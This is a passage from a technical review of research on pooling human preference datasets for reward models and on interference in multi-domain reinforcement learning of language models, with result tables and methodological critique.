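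The average again hides large differences between tests. On RewardBench, a standard test of chat, safety and reasoning, the pooled model scored 79.5, and 25 of the 39 separate models scored higher, up to 88.1. On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, only one separate model scored higher than the pooled model.

Comparing two of the 39 datasets comes close to an experiment in adding one source. Both are versions of a mixture from the RLHFlow project and, judging by their names, they differ mainly in whether they include a small amount of safety data. The version with safety data averaged 68.9 and the one without it 66.2. Adding the safety data raised the RewardBench score from 79.2 to 84.9 but lowered the JudgeBench score from 65.7 to 63.6. JudgeBench has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

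In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a selective mixture, UltraMix, from five public datasets. They used other models to rate the quality of each prompt and score both answers, then kept mainly pairs with good prompts in which the labelled winner also got the higher score. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. The researchers used DPO, so their tests measure a language model's own answers rather than a reward model's scores.

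The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without pairs the scorer disagreed with | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture built without the score filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
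| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix beat each individual dataset and had the highest average on six other models. But without the score filter, the mixture did worse than TuluDPO alone. So combining the same sources could help or hurt, depending on which pairs the researchers kept.

Better filtering accounts for part of UltraMix's advantage. Applying the score filter to TuluDPO alone gave 47% of the improvement on Llama and 37% on Qwen. The first version of the mixture, with 170,000 pairs, was no better than filtered TuluDPO on either model. Djuhera and colleagues then checked which benchmarks this version did badly on, added 20,000 pairs for mathematics, code and instruction following, and reported results on the same benchmarks. Some of the remaining advantage may therefore come from fitting the mixture to those benchmarks.

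The UltraMix results also show why the single-task baseline matters. The code-only dataset matched or beat UltraMix on both coding tests in all eight models. Llama, for example, scored 70.68 on HumanEval after training on code alone and 69.05 after training on UltraMix. UltraMix kept only part of the code data, so the lower scores may come from having fewer code pairs rather than from interference. A developer might accept them anyway, since training on code alone cut Llama's score on a science reasoning test from 54.95 to 45.05.

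### Conflict or bad labels

A mixture can fail because its datasets reflect conflicting preferences or because some of its labels are wrong. Wrong labels seem to be common. Djuhera and colleagues scored five datasets with a reward model, which disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels in four of them. Removing those pairs improved the average result for every dataset on both main models.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they curated a growing pool of public data over eight rounds. Reward models trained on the uncurated data improved from 70.0 to 72.2, while those trained on the smaller, filtered set improved from 71.0 to 79.0. Putting discarded pairs back with their labels reversed raised the final score to 83.0. Reversing random labels would have added nothing useful, so many of the discarded labels must have been consistently wrong by the standard of the tests.

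But this kind of filtering removes disagreement along with mistakes. Liu and colleagues compared labels with the judgement of people who followed one detailed set of guidelines, and with models trained on those people's labels. A pair labelled by a group with different tastes would look like an error, and the filter would discard or reverse it. In a later check, people agreed with 92% of the reversals, which suggests that most of the reversed labels really were mistakes, but the check doesn't show how other groups would have judged the same pairs.

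Random labeling errors do less damage than one might expect. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in each of four datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As long as most labels for similar answers are right, random errors shrink the differences between scores but don't reverse them. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If one dataset consistently rewards confident but false answers, a reward model will learn to reward them too, just as it learns a real preference.

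### Length, duplicates and the choice of test

Differences in answer length can make two datasets look more opposed than they are. In Le and colleagues' three helpfulness datasets, the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 59% of pairs. In their three harmlessness datasets, it is preferred in only 34% to 43%, probably because refusals tend to be short. A reward model that simply favoured longer answers would therefore score above chance on every helpfulness test and below chance on every harmlessness test. This shortcut could explain some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but not all of it. It would score about 43% on Anthropic's harmlessness data, only a little below chance, while Bai and colleagues found results much worse than chance.

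Another possible problem is that a reward model can learn little from comparing near-identical answers. Shen and colleagues tested this with training sets of equal size and found that choosing pairs with clearly different answers often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

Duplicates change how much weight each source has in a mixture without the developer noticing. TuluDPO already contains much of UltraFeedback, so merging the two would count the shared pairs twice. Djuhera and colleagues removed such duplicates. Liu and colleagues' pool of 39 datasets includes several versions of the OLMo and Tulu mixtures. These versions probably share many pairs, so the full pool may give some sources far more weight than others. Zeng and colleagues used each web-answer pair more than twice on average, but this repetition is less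 of a concern because the pooled and single-dataset models had the same repeats.

The choice of test can also affect whether pooling appears to hurt. One of Liu and colleagues' datasets contains 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The model trained on it had the highest score, 69.4, on a benchmark that also uses votes from that site, while the pooled model scored 65.5. But averaged over all seven benchmarks, the Arena model was 7.2 points behind the pooled one. Pooling would therefore look harmful to a developer who wants to please that site's users, but very helpful to one who needs a general reward model.

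### Dataset size

More training data can lower a reward model's benchmark score even when all the data comes from one source. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on samples of different sizes from each of four datasets. Larger samples improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often made no difference to RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. A drop on a general benchmark after datasets are merged is therefore weak evidence that the datasets conflict.

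Comparisons of pooled and single-source training hold different quantities fixed. Zeng and colleagues kept the amount of target data the same and made the pooled dataset five times as large. That comparison suits a developer who already has the target labels and is deciding whether to add others. Liu and colleagues fixed neither the amount of target data nor the total amount of data, and UltraMix differs in size from all five of its sources.

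None of these experiments compares training on 40,000 pairs from the target dataset with training on 40,000 drawn from all five. A developer who hasn't bought any labels yet needs that comparison, because on a fixed budget each pair bought for another task means one fewer for the target. Pooling would probably look worse on that test than in Zeng and colleagues' table, where pairs from other datasets were added without removing any from the target dataset.

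## Studies of annotators whose judgements conflict

When a dataset has only one label per pair, researchers cannot tell whether an unusual label reflects a mistake or a different taste. They need labels from several people on the same pair, and ideally more than one label from the same person.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2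 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the alternative.

Disagreement rates depend on how many people label each pair. If four annotators have identical tastes but each picks the wrong answer 12% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on about 40% of pairs. Comparing two sets of labels gives a lower figure. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that trained in-house annotators and outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one side called a tie. But many of the 209 pairs involved logic, mathematics or general knowledge, where taste matters less.

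Zhang, Wang and colleagues also read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by probable cause. The table shows the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Probable cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
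| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotators' errors. The table only partly supports this. Its last row counts mistakes in the answers, which annotators may miss or judge differently, but not annotators' own slips, which leave no trace in the text. If someone clicks the wrong button when comparing two answers of different lengths, the slip looks like a disagreement about length.

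### Testing whether disagreement is noise

Having annotators label the same pair twice is a better test. If they all had the same preferences and differed only through random errors, a person's second label would match their first no more often than another person's label would. If annotators agree with themselves more often than with each other, that is evidence that their preferences really differ.

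The gap between how often annotators repeat their own labels and how often they agree with each other also gives a rough measure of how much their preferences differ. A person with a settled preference who slips 10% of the time will repeat their own label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If two such people agree on only 65% of pairs, their settled preferences must differ on about 27% of them.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should run such tests before deciding how to combine labels. They cite Philip Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. In two feedback datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness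 for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Labels from inconsistent annotators are poor evidence of lasting differences in values, but they aren't random errors that cancel out as a dataset grows. Removing these annotators could introduce bias if some groups find the task more confusing than others.

A repeat test also can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each could still repeat their own labels every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a misunderstanding calls for better instructions, whereas a real difference in values may call for separate models.

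*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some preferences are weak. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps, which suggests that many of them cared little about which answer they chose. But some people who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so failing to notice doesn't prove that they had no preference.

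Trained experts can disagree widely even with a shared rubric, which suggests that carelessness and ignorance don't cause most disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health prompts. On a standard measure of reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum, the eight rating criteria scored between 0.087 and 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

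In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Some of this gap might disappear if they compared answers instead of scoring them, because a strict rater who takes a point off every answer still ranks the answers the same way. Jafari and colleagues show that experts can disagree for considered reasons, but they didn't train a reward model, so their results don't show whether pooling the ratings would harm anyone.

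### Score gaps on divided pairs

A pooled reward model could at least reflect disagreement by giving the two answers similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 500 new pairs from each dataset to test whether this happens. They trained one set of reward models on the majority's label for each pair and another on every annotator's label.

Both kinds of model gave similar score gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. Training on every label made the MultiPref model less confident in general. Its average probability for the answer it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with agreement, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. But the model still couldn't identify which pairs would divide people.

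The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a strongly divided pair has a smaller score gap than a pair without such a division. Guessing would give 0.5. The models trained on every label did slightly worse, scoring 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

This is probably because the model has to judge new pairs from general patterns. If most annotators like detail, it will favour the more detailed answer even where annotators disagree about whether detail is better. More labels per pair don't correct this unless the model can also learn what makes an answer divisive.

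Automatic evaluation can hide the same problem. A language model used as a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which they agreed. On a set of especially divisive prompts from the WildBench benchmark, the judge always ranked compliant answers above refusals. A developer who relied on this judge wouldn't notice if the model got worse for users who wanted it to refuse.

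These experiments show that pooled reward models don't account for disagreement, but not how much better any group would do with its own model, because the researchers didn't train one for each group.

### Helpful and harmless labels with the objective hidden

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, both separately and together, to compare the effects of pooling across objectives instead of groups of people. The pooled data did not indicate which objective each label was based on.

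At first this caused little trouble, because the pooled model could infer the objective from the prompt, as Anthropic's mixed models could. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective, so that the same kind of prompt came with both kinds of label. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with their labels 63% of the time, which the researchers say is similar to how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators.

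They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer the higher score, and how accurately it predicted people's choices on ordinary helpfulness pairs.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
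|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard pooled model showed negative transfer in both directions, doing worse than each single-objective model at that model's own task. It preferred 47 of the 187 harmful answers, compared with 7 for the harmless-only model, and was 4.4 points less accurate on helpfulness than the helpful-only model. Some of the loss in helpfulness may come from less training, since the pooled model was trained on each pair once and the others on theirs twice. Because of the relabelling, the experiment shows what hidden context can do but does not estimate how much harm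 it does in ordinary datasets.

The last four rows come from distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a spread, and the other assigns probabilities to ten score levels. Both are trained so that scores drawn from the predicted ranges make the observed labels likely. If an answer wins under one objective and loses under the other, a wide range fits the labels better than any single score.

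The researchers summarised the effect of hidden context as

r² = variance of mean scores / (variance of mean scores + average variance within an answer's range)

The first variance is taken across answers. For the mean-and-spread model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The drop revealed the mixture even though the model had not been told there were two objectives. But r² is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the ten-level model also scored 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone. A developer with only one mixed dataset could easily misread the number.

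The predicted ranges can also make the reward model more cautious. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. One jailbreak prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The distributional model gave the harmful article a higher mean score than the refusal but also a wider range, so scoring by the bottom 1% put the refusal ahead. Across all 187 pairs, the cautious ten-level model scored the harmful answer higher in 25, about half as many as the standard pooled model. It still did much worse than the harmless-only model.

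Caution works here because the low end of the range happens to reflect harmlessness. But the method penalises any answer whose labels conflict, including one that is very valuable to a minority and mildly annoying to everyone else.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested distributional models on disagreement between real annotators, which was harder to detect. On MultiPref, the original mean-and-spread method had an AUROC of 0.549 and an accuracy of only 53.3%. Their improved version, which also learned from ties and the strength of each preference, had an AUROC of 0.615 and an accuracy of 66.4%, about the same as a standard reward model's. A third version, which predicted the spread of annotators' 1-to-5 scores, had an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These models detect disagreement better than guessing would, but they would still miss many divided pairs.

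### Prompts that give the objective away

Siththaranjan and colleagues had to relabel their data because the prompts revealed the objective. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) examines what goes wrong when a reward model relies on that clue. People who write their own prompts often have a purpose that affects both what they ask and how they judge the answers. A medical expert, for example, may ask about specialised topics and also prefer technical language. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether technical answers suit the topic or the expert.

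This experiment used the relabelled data from the earlier one and varied how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's objective. At a setting of 0.5, the prompt gave no information about the objective. At 1.0, helpfulness labels came only with ordinary prompts and harmlessness labels only with provocative ones, as in Anthropic's original data. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, half for each objective. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the model received the objective as an input, so this context wasn't hidden.

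The table gives the basic model's accuracy on new pairs.

| Match between prompt type and objective in training | Matching test pairs | Mismatched test pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 60.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 61.3% | 59.6% | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 58.4% | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 63.7% | 56.7% | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 64.2% | 55.9% | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 54.9% | 9.2 |

At 1.0, accuracy falls by 9.2 points when the correlation breaks, for instance when someone who wants help sends a prompt that resembles a provocation. Poor labels on the mismatched pairs can't explain most of the drop, since the model trained at 0.5 predicted those labels with 60.0% accuracy. A developer who tested only on matching pairs would miss the drop and think the strongly correlated data was better.

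Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave each objective its own output and also trained the shared part of the network to discard information that would reveal the objective. Together, these changes raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 55.9% to 58.9% at a setting of 0.9. At 1.0, accuracy was 53.5%, slightly lower than the basic model's. Even a few mismatched examples seem to help more than a better design, because without any the model has no evidence about such cases.

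The experiment makes the result from Anthropic's mixed data less reassuring. One reward model learned both standards from that data, but its success may depend on users continuing to send the kind of prompt that went with each standard in training. The experiment doesn't measure negative transfer, since a model trained only on helpfulness labels for ordinary prompts would also lack evidence about provocative ones.

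### Differences between populations

The annotators in most preference datasets are anonymous. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded who gave each rating. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

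The models' ranking varied between groups. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Chance may account for some of this, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Participants chose their own topics, so a model could do badly in one region because of what people there asked about. But participants still differed when their prompts were nearly identical, as in a cluster of conversations about whether God exists.

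Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. Choices made only by men tended to be worse for the US population as a whole than those made by a representative sample, and choices made only by white participants tended to be worse for non-white participants. In the US sample, a person would prefer even the most popular model to three others picked at random only 45% of the time.

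These simulations show harm from leaving people out, which is close to the opposite of harm from pooling. They don't test whether non-white participants would have done better by choosing for themselves than as part of a representative sample. The participants also chose between finished models, so the results aren't direct evidence about training a model on mixed feedback.

Ordinary datasets may understate such differences because the answers annotators compare are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, conducted for the *Community Alignment* dataset. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with answers written to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. Nearly all of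 the 21 language models tested in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range of their answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

Religious and secular annotators may choose the same answer if none of the options expresses a religious outlook. The researchers found that a set of four answers sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

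Another experiment tested how well training could move a model towards one set of values, using GPT-4o in place of people who held them. Models trained with ordinary answers beat the original model only about half the time, as an unchanged model would. Models trained with deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

This matters for measuring negative transfer because each of those models served a single set of values. Answers that are too similar would therefore also weaken the single-task baseline, and a pooled model could match it without serving the group well.

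The researchers used varied answers to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. About two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. The survey and dataset show that people differ across and within countries. The training experiments show that poor data collection can hide those differences, but they don't compare a pooled model with one trained for a single group.

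### Pooled models against a group's own model

Direct comparisons using real annotators are rare. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used 21 annotators' labels on summaries of Reddit posts to sort the annotators into two groups by similarity of preferences. A reward model trained on everyone's labels predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while models trained separately on each group scored 53.2% and 52.7%.

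The direction of the result fits the idea that pooling hurts, but all three models were barely better than guessing. Models that have learned so little about anyone's preferences can't show much about whether those preferences conflict. The paper also gives only one overall figure for the pooled model, so it isn't clear how much either group lost.

Other researchers assume the harm from the start. *PAFO* (2026) treats a reward model trained on mixed data as a model of the majority, then trains it further on a minority's labels. The assumption is reasonable because averaging favors the larger group, and it has held for simulated users. Community Alignment would allow a stronger test with real people, since half its annotators made at least 67 comparisons each. Researchers could train one model on a single group's labels and another on those labels plus everyone else's, then test both on new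 labels from that group.

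## Experiments on language models trained across several domains

A language model trained on both arithmetic and coding can do worse at coding than one trained on coding alone, even though there is no dispute about whether an arithmetic answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Results from experiments since 2025 differ on how often this happens and how much performance drops.

### Mixed, sequential and merged training

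Mixed training puts prompts from every domain into each batch. Each answer goes to its own domain's scorer, such as unit tests for code or a reward model for chat, and the algorithm adds up the resulting parameter changes. Sequential training finishes one domain before starting the next.

Developers can also train a specialist for each domain from the same starting model and then combine the specialists. Merging their parameters takes the least compute. If mathematics training raises a parameter by 0.4 and coding training lowers it by 0.2, a plain average of the two specialists raises it by 0.1. The TIES method drops very small changes and averages only the remaining changes in the direction with the larger total, so it raises the parameter by 0.4.

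The other way is distillation, in which a single student model learns to imitate the specialists. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each prompt, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the specialist for that domain.

### Gradient conflict and gradient surgery

A task's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that task fastest. In a model with two parameters, task A's gradient might be (1, 0) and task B's (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives −0.6. A negative result means the gradients conflict, so a small step along either gradient makes the other task worse.

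Plain mixing adds the two gradients and gets (0.4, 0.8). A step in that direction still improves each task, but only 0.4 times as fast as a step along that task's own gradient would.

Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part. To protect task A, it subtracts the part of B's gradient that points against A's:

(−0.6, 0.8) − (−0.6 / 1) × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

The 1 in the fraction is the squared length of A's gradient. The standard method also removes the part of A's gradient that opposes B's, which leaves (0.64, 0.48). It then adds the two adjusted gradients to get (0.64, 1.28).

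That sum points in the same direction as the (0.4, 0.8) from plain mixing and is 1.6 times as long. When two gradients have equal length, surgery therefore changes only the size of the step. When one gradient is longer, surgery also changes the step's direction. If A's gradient is (3, 0), plain mixing gives (2.4, 0.8), and a step in that direction makes task B worse. Surgery gives (1.92, 2.24), which improves both tasks.

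Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, apply gradient surgery separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block in one layer. A conflict in one module therefore doesn't change the gradients in the others.

### Domains with checkable answers

*To Mix or To Merge* found little interference between its five domains, all scored with automatic checks. Coding was the only domain where its mixed model scored clearly below a specialist, by about two points.

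The mixed model's gain of about three points on AIME 2025 comes from four problems, which improved by 21 to 50 percentage points. On the other 26, the specialist scored about 2 points higher on average. The paper's text reports 16 gains and 11 losses on the 30 problems, but its table shows 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties.

The paper also reports that mixed training took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train five specialists and combine them by distillation. The mixed model took 10,051 GPU hours, while the specialists took 15,779 and the distillation another 1,452. But the specialists trained for 2,000 steps in total and the mixed model for 1,000, so much of the difference comes from stopping earlier. The mixed model also beat the model merged from shorter specialist runs, which had about the same total training as the mixed model, and this is better evidence for mixing.

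Measurements of the parameters also suggest that these domains are compatible. Nearly half of the weights that changed in at least one of two specialist models changed in both, compared with 18% expected by chance. Where both models changed a weight, the changes tended weakly to be in the same direction.

However, checkable answers don't guarantee a good result. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, using automatic checks for all three. The table gives average scores on each domain's tests.

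| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| That domain alone | 47.48 | 73.95 | 61.98 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 |
| All three | 49.75 | 73.6 | 49.73 |

(The last code score is calculated from the overall average.) Adding another domain always lowered puzzle scores, while mathematics and code scores mostly rose slightly or stayed the same. Training on mathematics and puzzles without code also lowered the code score to far below the starting model's 67.46.

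*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for such differences. The researchers trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six domains, using 3,000 examples from each. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the models trained on other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved meaningfully only when the models trained on that same kind of task. The researchers suggest that the models had already seen plenty of mathematics, code and science during pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring those skills out. This would explain why data from other domains can't replace puzzle data, but not why adding it to puzzle data would do harm.

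### Mixtures that include chat or creative writing

Cai and colleagues trained models on both mathematics, scored by matching answers, and general chat, scored by a reward model. Every run made two passes through each domain's prompts, so the combined models were trained on as much of each domain as the single-domain models were. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

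| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |

A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. Mixing the two kinds of data did about as badly. Changing the proportions didn't solve the problem, since even a mixture with 90% mathematics did worse at mathematics than training only on mathematics.

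The chat score is less reliable than it looks. It averages three tests graded by language models, and nearly all of the mixed model's loss comes from one of them, AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The mixed model won 26.2% of those comparisons and the chat specialist won 57.2%. The mixed model scored 2.4 points higher than the specialist on WildBench and 1.0 point lower on creative writing. With instruction following added to the mixture as a third domain, the mixed model's chat average rose to 49.3, above the specialist's, so the original loss may be partly an accident of one training run.

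*CARE-RL* reports smaller but more even drops in score for a 4-billion-parameter model. Mixing domains lowered mathematics from 61.7 to 60.1, chat from 45.1 to 43.3 and instruction following from 38.6 to 35.9. These results need some caution because, in the paper's tables for another model, several baseline scores exactly match those of Cai and colleagues, including some that the two papers list under different benchmarks.

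In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length and trained it on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They measured all four skills after each stage.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
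| After code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| After mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| After questions | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| After writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| After a short return to mathematics | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |
| Specialist in each domain | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 |
| Mixed training | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 |

The last two stages lowered the model's mathematics score by 8.83 points, and a short return to mathematics training restored nearly all of the loss, so the skill was evidently still easy to recover. Code training alone had raised the mathematics score by over 16 points, so the same model shows both strong positive transfer and strong interference. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

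Lin and colleagues found a more severe failure in a 30-billion-parameter model. Training on a mix of mathematics, code, instructions and chat lowered its coding score from 33.1% to 26.0%. These scores compare the model with its starting point rather than with a model specialized in coding, but a quarter of the training examples were code, so such a large drop is hard to explain without interference or a badly tuned run.

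### Reward type and kind of task

The next table gives the mixed model's score minus the specialist's, averaged over the tests in each domain.

| Study | Mathematics | Code | Chat or writing | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | +3.3 | −2.0 | | Instructions +2.1, tools +1.6, science +0.4 |
| Li and colleagues, all three domains | +2.3 | −0.3 | | Puzzles −12.3 |
| Cai and colleagues, two domains | −2.4 | | −9.9 | |
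| *CARE-RL* | −1.6 | | −1.8 | Instructions −2.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | −2.0 | −4.1 | +0.7 | Questions −1.2 |

Mathematics improved in both studies that used only automatic checks and got worse in all three that included chat or writing. This is the best evidence that the kind of reward or task matters, but the five studies also differ in their models, data and training settings, so they can't establish it. Reward models also can't be the whole explanation, because the largest loss in the table is for puzzles, in a study with only automatic checks. In Ding and colleagues' sequence, most of the loss in mathematics came from question answering, which used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Creative writing, which a language model judged, lowered the mathematics score by only another 2.2 points, and mixing didn't lower the writing score.

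Another proposal is that reasoning domains help one another while open-ended chat conflicts with them. Cai and colleagues noticed that mathematics training makes a model's choice of words more predictable, while chat training makes it more varied. A model whose word choice has become predictable tries fewer kinds of answer when chat training begins, so it has less to learn from.

For each domain, Ding and colleagues listed the most active 10% of neurons in each layer. Mathematics and question answering, both reasoning domains, had the most similar lists, and the worst interference was between them. Code also overlapped with mathematics, but training on code helped mathematics. Creative writing had little in common with any other domain. Sharing neurons seems to make a strong effect more likely, without determining whether the effect is good or bad.

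### Format, answer length and amount of training

Some apparent interference is a formatting problem. Li and colleagues trained a chat-tuned model on puzzles with one prompt template, then tested it on mathematics. It scored 73.2 with the same template and 1.8 with another. Changing a few words around the question can't have removed the model's mathematical ability, so the second score mostly measures whether the answer was in the expected form.

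Models that start with little instruction training are more likely to get worse in one domain when trained on another. When Li and colleagues trained on code alone, a raw base model's score on a standard mathematics test fell from 56.4 to 50.8, while the chat-tuned version's score rose from 69.0 to 72.0. They found that code training had made the base model's answers inconsistent in format. Differences in the starting model could explain part of the disagreement between studies. *To Mix or To Merge* first trained its model on about 14 million example answers, while Cai and colleagues started from base models. But Ding and colleagues started from a model with extensive instruction training and still saw losses.

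The effect of answer length is harder to assess. *To Mix or To Merge* allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, while Cai and colleagues allowed 4,096, which left less room for long mathematical reasoning. Cai and colleagues also penalized overlong answers in their mixed training, although they had found that such a penalty slightly lowered chat scores in sequential training. Part of the chat loss may come from that penalty. Testing this would require runs that differ only in how they treat length.

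Unequal training explains some results better than others. Li and colleagues' settings specify 25 passes through the data when training on puzzles alone, but 12 whenever the mixture includes mathematics. The model wrote more answers per prompt in the mixed runs, which makes up for some of the difference, but less training could still account for part of the 12-point loss on puzzles. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the mixed model trained less on mathematics than the specialist did, so its gain in mathematics must have another source, such as longer training overall. Cai and colleagues gave each domain the same number of passes in every run, so a lack of training can't explain the losses they found.

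### Training order and Nemotron-Cascade

Cai and colleagues recommend training on chat before mathematics, because chat keeps the model's answers varied. Their results support this only for some models. For Qwen, that order was slightly better in both domains. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it gave a chat score of −0.1, compared with 31.0 for the reverse order.

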